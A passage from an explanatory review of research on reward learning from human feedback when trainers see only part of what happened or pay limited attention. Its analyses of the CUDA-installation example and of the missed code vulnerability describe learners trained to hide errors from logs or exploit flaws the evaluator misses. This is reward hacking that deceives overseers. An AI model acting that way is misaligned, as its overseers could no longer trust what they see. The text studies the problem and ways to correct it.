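A blurred view can be better than a blocked one. Suppose the trainer sees a noisy version of what happened, reasons perfectly from it, and gives every course some probability in advance. Lang and colleagues show that the labels then determine the return function if the noise is mathematically reversible, even if the algorithm doesn't know what the trainer saw on each occasion. It isn't enough for each state to produce a different pattern of noise. In one of their examples, three states produce three possible observations with these probabilities:

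| State | Observation 1 | Observation 2 | Observation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Third | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Anyone who could look at the same state many times would eventually recognise it. But because the third row is the average of the first two, the labels don't fully determine the states' values. If the trainer thinks the states equally likely in advance, adding 1 to the values of the first two and subtracting 2 from the value of the third changes none of the labels.

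### Corrected RLHF in four installation tasks

The correction to RLHF is simple if B is available. For each label, the software computes the reward model's return for every course the trainer considers possible, averages these returns weighted by the trainer's belief, and puts the averages into the Bradley–Terry formula. The rest of the training stays the same. Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited data this procedure finds the true return function, up to a constant and the ambiguity.

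The researchers tested it on the CUDA and NumPy installation examples, with two settings for each. A simulated trainer supplied exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of courses, and the researchers then computed the best policy for the fitted rewards. The table shows the chosen policy in each setting, with its true return in brackets. The penalty r is 1 throughout.

| Task, chance of success and trainer's belief | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected RLHF | Best possible return |
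|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50%, p_hide = 0.5 | Hides errors (3) | Hides errors (3) | 3.5 |
| CUDA, 10%, p_hide = 0.9 | Installs with normal logging (−2.5) | Stops after the drivers (1) | 1 |
| NumPy, 50%, p_default = 0.9 | Stops after Python (1) | Installs with default logging (3) | 3 |
| NumPy, 50%, p_default = 0.1 | Installs with verbose logging (2.5) | Installs with default logging (3) | 3 |

Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three of four settings, but Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck, because the CUDA task has an ambiguity in both settings. All ten training runs gave the same result, so the luck presumably comes from where the fitting procedure tends to settle rather than from chance differences between runs.

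The ambiguity arises because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the learner arranged to hide errors. The labels determine only the average value of these two kinds of success. If the trainer thinks they are equally likely, every label stays the same when we add 100 to the value of a success with error-hiding and subtract 100 from the value of one without it. An algorithm that chose those values would train the learner to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the trainer's beliefs.

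The silent log in the NumPy task is ambiguous too, but the algorithm can work out the value of stopping after Python from logs that have only one explanation. Doing nothing is worth 0, and a visible NumPy failure without Python is worth −1, so a failure costs 1. A visible failure after installing Python is worth 0, so stopping after Python must be worth 1. If the trainer is 90% sure that silence means success and values the silent log at 5.5, then a silent success is worth x, where

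0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5

This gives x = 6, which is the correct value.

The experiment confirms the theory, but under very favourable conditions. It involved only eight courses of behaviour, and the algorithm was given the trainer's exact beliefs. The correction also doesn't always help. Lang and colleagues constructed another case in which some return functions that fit the labels lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would choose.

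### Nobody can write down a real person's B

The main objection to this approach is that B isn't available for real people. If the cleaning robot worked for 20 hours instead of two, the matrix would need more than a million columns. People don't assign probabilities to a million histories, and different trainers would interpret the same observation differently. Even for a perfectly rational trainer, one would have to specify which policies the trainer thought likely before seeing anything.

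Lang and colleagues suggest learning a model of the trainer's beliefs, but the labels alone are not enough to learn one. A trainer who chooses at random between a cleaning robot and a waiting robot may think the two activities are equally good, or may think the robot alternates between them. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that one can't learn both a person's values and their way of choosing from their behaviour without further assumptions. The algorithm would need separate evidence about beliefs, such as trainers' answers when asked what they think happened.

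One reply is that B doesn't have to be exactly right. Theorem 5.4 covers an algorithm that uses a slightly wrong matrix and picks the return function that fits the trainer's values best. If there is no ambiguity and the error in the matrix, ρ, is small enough, then

size of the error in the returns ≤ ρ × size of the true returns × Q

The factor Q depends on B and Γ, and it is large if some difference between return functions hardly affects what the trainer expects. The bound also limits how much true return a policy trained on the inferred returns can lose.

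The robot example illustrates how strong this guarantee is. If the trainer thinks the robot will continue the same activity with probability q, the difference between the two observations is 2q(c − w). Suppose q is 0.8 but the algorithm uses 0.7. It then divides 3.2 by 1.4 instead of 1.6 and gets about 2.3 for c − w instead of 2. The error is harmless here because the robot should clean whenever c is greater than w, but it would matter if the robot had to weigh cleaning against something else.

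With c = 2 and w = 0, the error in the returns is about 8% of their size. The theorem only just applies to an error this large, and its bound is nearly four times the size of the returns. If q is 0.05, the algorithm's value for q must be within about 0.0006 of the truth for the theorem to apply. At that q, the trainer chooses the cleaning robot only 55% of the time, so the algorithm would also need many more labels. Theorem 5.4 shows that the method tolerates small errors, but not that a realistic guess at someone's beliefs would be accurate enough.

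*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* gives a more detailed account of how errors in beliefs affect a learned reward. In its setting the learner, not the trainer, lacks the state. The learner estimates the state from noisy observations, using an imperfect model of the environment that it has learned from data. The imperfect model adds a new error to the estimate at every step, and the reward is then fitted to these estimates. After t steps, the expected error in the belief is at most

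(1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α) × the bound on the error added at each step

where α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) and has to be less than 1. The coefficient κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap whatever the current state is, and κ_Φ measures the same for observations. Both go up to 1, which means complete overlap. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, then α is 0.5 and the accumulated error never exceeds twice the one-step bound. If κ_P is only 0.6, α reaches 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. The environment therefore has to forget its past quickly, which software installation does not do, since drivers stay installed.

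More comparisons then reduce part of the error in the learned reward, but not the part due to the mistaken beliefs. The cleaning robot has the same problem, since even unlimited labels gave 2.3 instead of 2. But the bounds don't carry over directly, because they describe a machine's calculation about the state, not a person's interpretation of a video or a log.

Lang and colleagues also mention ways to avoid modelling the trainer's beliefs, such as letting the trainer question the learner about what happened, or combining partial views with full ones, which are harder to obtain. Questioning the learner creates a new difficulty, because someone has to translate the learner's internal representation of events into terms the trainer understands.

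### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré respond to the objection by modelling less. They assume people judge behaviour by a limited number of features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security flaw. Each course of behaviour has a true strength for each feature, and its return is the sum of these strengths, each weighted by how much the trainer values that feature. The trainer judges an observation in the same way, but uses the strengths they believe are present. The model also covers a trainer who has all the data but misunderstands it.

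In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child called Alice gives four stories numerical scores, which are simpler to work with than comparisons. The algorithm knows how strongly she perceives each feature in each story, but not which features she likes.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
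| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 show that non-linear storytelling is worth 2 to Alice and moral lessons are worth −1. The other two stories show that rule-breaking is worth −2 and scariness is worth 1. Four scores are enough to predict her opinion of any story whose features the algorithm can measure.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. This is guaranteed if the true features of every possible course are a weighted combination of the features the trainer believes they see in the observations. The trainer can misjudge some observations, but must at least sometimes notice any flaw that can occur.

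In a second example, an evaluator looks at four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Since the evaluator never believes they are looking at a vulnerability, their feedback contains no information about how much they dislike one, and a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the feedback perfectly. Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability the evaluator does notice, removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the first one. But the algorithm needs information about which vulnerability the evaluator missed. Otherwise it would treat the favourable score for the flawed code as evidence that vulnerabilities are acceptable.

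Prior knowledge about what people value can also remove ambiguity. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a simplified version of the robot hand, which moves around a two-by-two grid and gets a reward for pressing a button when directly over it. The evaluator sees the grid from the side, so they can tell left from right but not up from down. Knowing that only pressing can earn a reward doesn't rule out a reward for pressing from one wrong square and an equal penalty for pressing from its mirror image, because the two cancel out in the evaluator's expectations. Also knowing that turning or reflecting the whole scene makes no difference to the evaluator rules this out, and the feedback then determines the return function.

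Numerical scores contain information that comparisons don't, because comparisons determine values only up to an additive constant. This was harmless when the unknowns were the returns of whole courses, but it can matter here. If Alice's scores were all 1 higher, her comparisons would be the same, but the solution would change to −3 for rule-breaking, 1 for non-linear storytelling, 0 for scariness and 1 for moral lessons. An algorithm with only her comparisons therefore couldn't tell whether she liked moral lessons. Lang and Forré show that this problem doesn't arise if the total strength of the features is the same for every course and every observation, but their practical proposal doesn't generally meet this condition.

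### Using a foundation model in place of the trainer's beliefs

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a person cares about, so Lang and Forré weaken the requirement again. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and feedback that the other allows. If a model covers the trainer's real belief model and is also complete, the algorithm can use it to recover the correct return function without knowing the real one. The covering model must be flexible enough to cover the trainer's real model, but extra flexibility can add ambiguity.

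Lang and Forré propose to build covering models from foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data, such as those behind chatbots. The procedure would work as follows:

1. **Represent what the trainer believes.** A version of the foundation model reads only what the trainer saw. Its internal activations stand in for the features that the trainer believes are present.
2. **Learn the trainer's values.** The researchers fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these activations, to predict the trainer's feedback.
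3. **Apply the values to what happened.** The original foundation model reads the full course of behaviour, and the same weights convert its activations into a return. The learner then trains on these returns.

This requires that the features people care about correspond to weighted sums of the model's activations. Lang and Forré point to research on sparse autoencoders, which translate a network's activations into features that people can interpret. The same translation has to work for both the full record and the trainer's beliefs. The foundation model must also be capable enough to recognise every relevant feature in the full record, including those the trainer can't judge.

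The hardest part is making the first version of the model reproduce the trainer's misunderstandings. If the trainer is only missing data, the same foundation model can be used for both steps, with its input restricted in the first. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model receives what the trainer saw while it learns from the labels, and receives the full record only later. It would have to interpret both kinds of input in the same terms, which a small network trained from scratch on one kind could not do.

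If the trainer lacks expertise, restricting the input isn't enough, because the model might notice things that the trainer missed. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model can imitate a person's answers while its activations still represent what the person got wrong, and some researchers have used such activations to detect when a model's output is false. An earlier version of the model might be about as capable as the trainer overall but miss different things.

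Lang and Forré report no experiments. Lang and colleagues tested four installation settings, but with a simulated trainer whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly, so neither paper shows that the method works with a real person's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest starting with simulated trainers in small environments, where researchers can calculate the ambiguity and predict the result. They also propose testing the hardest step directly by using sparse autoencoders to inspect the model that stands in for the trainer. If a trainer overlooks a vulnerability in code, the feature for that vulnerability should be missing from the model's activations.

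## Labels from evaluators with limited attention, in theory and in voting data

An evaluator can have the full record and the expertise to judge it but still not look closely enough. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* models this evaluator with a small change to the Bradley–Terry formula. With this change, the full-view guarantee no longer holds. Even unlimited labels don't determine the returns, and a reward model can rank options wrongly even if, in every pair, most evaluators chose the better option.

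### A default plus an attended difference

The model works with log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which are 0 for an even split and positive if evaluators usually pick the first option. In the standard formula the log-odds are β times the difference in return, with the same β for every question. The new formula is

log-odds of choosing the first option = η + β × Δ

The true difference, Δ, is how much better the evaluator would judge the first option to be after considering everything relevant. The default, η, is a pull towards one option that doesn't depend on Δ and comes from things like the option's position on the screen or its confident tone. The attention multiplier, β, can now vary from question to question.

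The formula is based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort. In that theory, β is 1 divided by the effort that information takes to get. β is high when one answer is gibberish and low when the evaluator would have to check a long argument line by line. The theory motivates the formula but doesn't strictly imply it.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gives an example of a default. Its evaluators tended to treat dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible.

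### Close differences and hidden ones

A near-even vote can come from a small difference or from a large one that few people noticed, as in these made-up cases:

| Case | True difference Δ | β | Default η | Vote for the better answer | Vote if β were 1 and η were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Hidden | 2 | 0.01 | 0 | 50.5% | 88% |
| Offset by a default | 2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 50% | 88% |

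Standard RLHF treats all three as close. This is harmless in the first row, where it hardly matters which answer the learner gives. In the other two, the reward model scores the worse answer almost as high as the better one, so the learner may settle on the worse answer if it is easier to produce.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts comparing AI systems that answer research questions agreed less when the systems were similar in quality. They agreed substantially more when the comparison covered only a strong, a middling and a weak system.

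Hidden differences are harder to study, because the experimenter has to know the right answer independently of the votes. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) met this requirement by using school-level maths problems. They damaged the reasoning in correct solutions without changing the final answer, for instance by deleting a step or shuffling the order. 195 American adults graded a mix of solutions and received a small bonus for each correct judgment. A judgment counted as correct if it gave a sound solution full marks or a flawed one less.

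| Solution | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 83.1% |
| Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | 80.3% |
| Flawed reasoning, right answer | 74.5% |

Graders found the flaw somewhat harder to catch when the answer was right. The problem was much bigger for missing steps than the average suggests, with accuracy close to chance. Inattention may not be the only cause, since some graders may have noticed the gap, filled it in themselves and seen nothing wrong with it.

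Both readings of an even vote assume there is a true difference to find. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions this, arguing that some labels come from people who have no settled preference. Closer attention would not reveal their preference, though it might lead them to form one.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Suppose answers A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. B's superiority over C is obvious, but A's advantages are hard to spot. This is an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, with its free scale set to 0.4:

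| Pair | True difference | β | Log-odds | Vote for the better answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right about every pair. But if evaluators compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. A learner trained on this reward model would produce B.

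This happens because the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their total wins when all pairs are equally common. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, or 64% overall, so it ranks above A. B does so well against C because its advantage is easy to see. A's advantage over C is larger, but few people notice it.

The ranking also depends on how often the evaluators judged each pair. If they compared B with C half as often as the other pairs, and voted in the same proportions, A would rank first by a narrow margin. So the fitted reward partly reflects how often the software presented each pair. If β were the same for every pair, this would make no difference given enough labels.

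### The cycle test

Some of these problems can be detected from the votes alone. If each option has a single score, the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. Here that sum is 0.4 + 2 = 2.4, which would mean a 92% vote for A, but the actual vote is 60%.

Equivalently, one can go round the cycle from A to B to C and back to A, adding up the log-odds:

0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2

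Scores can reproduce the votes exactly if and only if this sum is zero for every cycle. This test is stricter than checking for majorities that go in a circle. The votes here fail it even though their majorities rank A over B over C without contradiction.

If β is the same everywhere and there are no defaults, the votes pass the test. They can also pass when the scores are wrong. Suppose β is 0.5 and evaluators consistently prefer longer answers, which adds 1 to the log-odds of the longer of two answers. If the shorter answer's true score is higher by 1, its log-odds are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and it gets only 38% of the votes. As long as the preference for length acts like a fixed bonus for each answer, the reward model adds that bonus to the answer's score, and the log-odds around every cycle still sum to zero.

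### Why votes can't separate value from attention

Even a better algorithm can't recover A's true value from the votes in the example without further assumptions, because the votes depend only on the sum η + βΔ. If defaults are possible, one can pick any values for A, B and C and any multipliers, then choose defaults that produce the same votes, so the votes are as consistent with C being the best answer as with A being the best.

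Ruling out defaults helps a little, because the votes then determine which answer in each pair is better. An algorithm that looked only at majorities would therefore get this example right. But the votes still don't determine how much better, and neither do the choices of an evaluator who never errs. A could be worth 100 instead of 2 if β were about 0.004 for both of A's comparisons.

Statisticians already have models in which β varies, usually by person. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) tests methods that estimate a precision for each annotator and give less weight to inconsistent ones. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) models clinicians' ratings of answers to mental health questions with a slope and an offset for each annotator, which play the roles of β and η. With these adjustments, the answer that the question's creator preferred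 always ranked in the top three of five, whereas it sometimes ranked last without them.

These methods work because the same person answers many questions, so the software can estimate how reliable that person is. They don't help when nearly everyone misses the same evidence on a question.

### How many labels inattention costs

Even if we know β and there are no defaults, low attention is expensive. Suppose the first option is either better by δ or worse by δ, and we want to find out which with at most a 5% chance of error. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that any method needs at least

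3.24 / (β²δ²)

independent labels. For δ = 1, the slightly sharper version of this bound gives the third column below. The last column is an estimate of what a simple majority vote would need.

| β | Vote for the better option | Minimum for any method | Simple majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 325 | about 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | about 32,400 | about 108,000 |

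Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of labels needed by a hundred. For comparison, OpenAI's simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 labels. By the same arithmetic, doubling evaluators' attention has the same effect as collecting four times as many labels.

Collecting more labels on an evenly split pair adds almost no information if the split is due to inattention. The standard formula would still favor collecting them, because it implies that a label is most informative about a difference when the vote is close to even. If evaluators also have a default answer that outweighs the difference they attend to, more labels only make the algorithm more confident in the wrong answer.

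### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* applies the cycle test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people give a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better response. The data contain 57,477 votes on 64 models. The analysis excludes ties, which were 31% of the votes, and keeps only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This leaves 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

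Chance alone would keep the log-odds from adding up perfectly. To allow for this, the analysis fits ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, simulates 2,000 sets of votes from them, and measures the share of variation in the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce. This share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was below 3.5% in 95% of them. In the real votes, it was 4.2% (p = 0.008).

A single score per model comes very close to explaining the votes, but doesn't explain them fully. A fair coin flip carries 1 bit of information, and the best scores lose about 0.0034 bits per vote, or perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for noise. No individual cycle stands out. The result also depends somewhat on how the analysis treats ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both models raises the p-value to 0.06, and the effect is no longer significant if sparsely compared pairs are included as well.

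It is also hard to say that attention is the cause. The items being compared are models rather than individual responses, and the votes on each pair come from many different people using different prompts. If one model is better at code and another at poetry, the results for each pair depend on which prompts people used.

Pooling votes can produce cycles too, even if every voter is consistent. In Condorcet's classic example, three equal groups of voters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that majorities must form a cycle like this whenever every response loses to some other response.

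Pooled votes can fail the cycle test even when each voter passes it and all voters agree about what is better. Suppose everyone values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, but half the voters have a β of 2.7 and half have 0.45. Together they prefer A to B 77% of the time, and B to C equally often. To pass the test, the log-odds of A over C would have to equal the sum of the log-odds for those two pairs, which is 2.46, but they are only 1.76.

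A single person can also have circular preferences if they use several criteria. Someone might prefer the shorter of two answers unless the longer one is clearly more accurate. Suppose a medium answer is slightly more accurate than a short one, a long answer is slightly more accurate than the medium one, and the two small gains add up to a clear difference. This person prefers short to medium and medium to long, but long to short. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on this explanation with a reward model that has one part for overall quality and another for circular preferences about style.

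Researchers can sometimes test these explanations against each other. *TASTE* (2026) looks for majority cycles, where most designers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in designers' preferences among AI-generated graphics, judged on nine criteria. Random voting would produce cycles in 21% of cases, and opposing factions would produce more. The rate was at or below 21% for every criterion, and significantly below it for four, which suggests a weak shared ranking with a lot of individual noise. But this test detects only cycles, so it would miss the failure in the three-answer example. Pairwise votes also may not be enough to identify factions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that this takes rankings of three or more responses.

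### Response times and gaze in a perceptual task

Measuring β directly requires a task where the true difference is known. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* reanalyses a 2017 experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much better one bar was, on a scale from 0 to 3. They also recorded response times and eye movements.

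The estimated β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants, so at a difference of one level the least sensitive participant would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. Some of this variation is probably due to eyesight or effort, since β reflects everything that weakens a person's response to a real difference.

The average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference between them was largest. A single response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for a single choice. Choices carried so little mostly because the design was symmetrical, so one choice could indicate which bar was better but hardly anything about how much better it was.

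Gaze predicted choice much as a default option would. For each extra second that someone looked at one bar rather than the other, the log-odds of choosing it rose by 0.91, nearly as much as for a real improvement of one level. This doesn't show that looking causes choosing, because people may look longer at the option they already favour.

The paper recommends that annotation platforms record response times, to help distinguish close pairs from hidden differences. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) both use these times with the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up noisily in favour of one option until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. The drift is the average speed of this build-up. If one ignores the times, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. *In-Context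 Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a system that learns from examples in its input can't always adapt to a new person's values from choices alone, but can if it also has response times.

However, these methods set the drift equal to the difference in value, which assumes that the evaluator picks up the relevant evidence. In the hidden case from the table of near-even votes, if only 1% of a difference of 2 reaches the evaluator, the drift is 0.02, the same as in the close case. The model then predicts the same votes and response times for both cases, so response times can't be used to distinguish them. They can be used to identify someone who answers too hastily, because that person combines near-even votes with very fast responses, but not someone who reads patiently and still misses the flaw.

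### Time, length and agreement in real annotation

Response times have also been disappointing in real preference data. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method that treats fast choices as strong preferences. With simulated response times, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match ordinary training. The paper also tests it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators compared language-model responses, with four annotations per pair. There, the reward model scored 47.2% on a standard test, compared with 52.6% for ordinary training and 47.7% for the same method with random numbers in place of the times.

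The times mostly reflected how much there was to read. Within a typical annotator's work, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length and −0.08 with agreement among the four annotators. Longer texts had slightly less agreement (−0.07). Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the recorded times included filling in extra ratings and writing justifications, so a simpler task might give a clearer signal. Agreement was more useful as the measure of strength, and using it raised the score to 55.6%.

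Other studies also find that time spent is a poor measure of care. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked and corrected annotations suggested by an AI system. They averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 on each of the rest. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. However, when the researchers divided participants into quarters by time spent, the slower groups were more accurate, though they also changed more annotations that were already correct. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) reports that people comparing pieces of music listened longer when the comparison was difficult, not simply when the clips were longer. In the data with repeat votes, two listeners agreed about 70–75% of the time.

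de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, looked at reading itself. They blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses, so that annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each pair. Annotators spent a noticeable amount of time on only about 55% of the words in the responses. Some of the rest were words like "the", but people also skipped more towards the end of a response, especially in the one they rejected.

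Agreement between annotators was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators who disagreed read slightly more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and switched between the responses more often, while those who agreed reread more often. The share of words they covered made no difference to agreement.

de Langis and colleagues take this last result as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality. But agreement isn't the same as accuracy. If all three annotators skip the end of a response, they can easily agree and all miss an error there.

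People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had originally called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested memory over a much shorter interval. Fifty people chose between chatbot responses, and the next page sometimes showed the rejected response as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to object in 91% of 200 cases. Many evidently remembered little about what had distinguished the responses, though some may have noticed the switch but trusted the page. The result doesn't show that their original choices were wrong.

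*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* responded to the inconsistency by testing models only on the "much better" comparisons. This gives cleaner data and loses little if the other pairs are close. But evaluators will also tend to choose "slightly better" when a large difference is hard to notice, so the filter also removes the comparisons on which closer attention would have changed the answer.

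## Experiments on how people teach a learning agent

Annotators who compare chatbot responses usually judge finished work and never see how their judgments affect the learner. Someone who trains a learner live can watch it change and may adjust their teaching in response. The theory of RLHF assumes that each judgment reflects how good the behaviour seems. Psychologists and roboticists have tested similar assumptions by giving people a reward button and recording how they use it. People use the button to rate quality, but also to tell the learner what to do next and to mark progress.

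These experiments are hard to design because in live training every person ends up with a different learner. Researchers have several ways around this, each with a drawback. Apart from a maze study that varied the teacher's view, the experiments have mostly let people watch everything the learner did, so any implications of the results below for a trainer with a poor view are inferred.

### Sophie's Kitchen

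In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt.

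Sophie was a real learner that used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward that will follow each action in each state. Trainers could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The algorithm ignored which object they chose, so these object rewards served only as a record of what trainers were trying to communicate. All but one of the trainers taught Sophie the task.

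The instructions described rewards as feedback, which in reinforcement learning concerns what has already happened. But eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards about the object Sophie had last used. To check whether people were looking ahead, the researchers counted positive rewards for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie faced the shelf. Leaving an empty bowl or tray on the shelf is not part of making a cake, so the reward makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 people gave such hints.

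People also praised more than they blamed. About 70% of rewards were positive, and most trainers already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. Trainers may also have given up on punishment because Sophie didn't visibly react to it.

Finally, people adapted to the learner. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to give less feedback over time. In interviews, trainers said they had realised their feedback was helping. Many tried object rewards early on, then stopped when they correctly noticed that these worked no differently from ordinary rewards.

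Live training shows how people act when their feedback has real consequences, but the experimenter can't control the learner's behaviour. Each person's rewards affected what Sophie did next, and there was no comparison group. People may therefore have given rewards more often because they understood Sophie better, as the researchers think, or because there was more behaviour worth rewarding.

All three habits would probably do more harm if the trainer saw less. Someone who can't see what Sophie is holding might reward the next step they hope for, and the algorithm would credit whatever Sophie had just done. A trainer who prefers to give praise might praise anything without a visible fault. People stopped using object rewards because they could see that nothing changed, but a trainer with a poor view might not notice that.

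### A hidden person in place of the learner

*How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) describes a Wizard-of-Oz study by Kaochar and others, in which people taught a complex task to a supposed learning agent controlled by a hidden person. The teachers could reward the agent, demonstrate the task, teach concepts by example, or test what it had learned. Nobody taught by reward alone. Teachers used reward in 82% of cases, and in all but two of those they used another kind of teaching first. Of the teachers who used reward, 58% did so only after testing the agent.

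This design lets people teach in ways that no existing algorithm could learn from, so it is good for finding out how they would choose to teach. It doesn't show whether those choices would work on a real algorithm. The hidden person is also hard to standardise. Knox and colleagues point out that a human pupil who follows an experimenter's rules spends mental effort on them, which may affect how well the pupil learns.

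These teachers seem to have used reward mostly to grade performances they had set up themselves. A trainer who has only a reward button and a partial recording can't set up a test. If the pattern holds more widely, such a trainer has to use reward to judge behavior they didn't set up, which people with other options rarely did.

### TAMER predicts what the trainer will reward

Sophie's algorithm treated people's rewards as something to accumulate over time. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed a different reading. They argued that a person who rewards an action has already thought about its long-term effects, so the learner doesn't need to add up future rewards. Their algorithm, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), works as follows:

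1. **Predict.** For each action a available in state s, the learner predicts the trainer's feedback, Ĥ(s, a). In the early versions this is a weighted sum of features of the state and action.
2. **Act.** The learner takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. **Compare.** If the trainer gives feedback h, the error is h − Ĥ(s, a).
4. **Update.** Each weight changes by a step size × the error × the value of its feature.

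If the learner predicts a reward of 1 for an action and the trainer gives 3, the error is 2, and the learner will predict more reward for similar actions. If the trainer gives no feedback, its predictions stay the same, since the trainer may have looked away. The learner also doesn't need to try actions at random, because a trainer who dislikes an action can punish it until the learner predicts more reward for another one.

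In fast tasks, the learner has to work out which action the trainer's feedback refers to. TAMER divides the credit among recent actions according to how long people take to respond. In Mountain Car, where a car rocks back and forth to get up a hill, the learner acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that all response delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

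Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, a game in which the player arranges falling pieces into complete lines. By the third game, their learners cleared about 66 lines on average. The best automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, learners trained by 19 people did better than two versions of a standard algorithm over 20 attempts.

Knox and Stone leave for future work the question of how to handle behaviour that is sometimes hidden or whose results come late. Two difficulties seem likely. Like ordinary RLHF, TAMER attaches feedback to what the learner did, not to what the trainer thought it did, so if a robot's hand hovers near an object and the trainer approves because it seems to be grasping it, the robot would learn to hover. And if a robot breaks a cup out of sight and the trainer finds the pieces a minute later, TAMER would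 attach the punishment to whatever the robot was doing less than a second before the trainer pressed the key.

### Teachers against critics

Knox and colleagues used TAMER and Tetris to test whether people's beliefs about the learner matter. They randomly assigned people to two groups, telling 27 that the learner would learn from their feedback and 30 that they were critiquing a recording of a learner. Both groups were in fact training a live learner. People pressed one key to give positive feedback on the latest piece and another to give negative feedback. Repeated presses made the feedback stronger, on a scale from −4 to 4.

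Random assignment makes the groups comparable apart from the belief, so a difference between them would be evidence that the belief caused it. The method works only if people believe what the experimenter tells them. A critic who noticed the supposed recording responding to their key presses might have stopped believing it was a recording.

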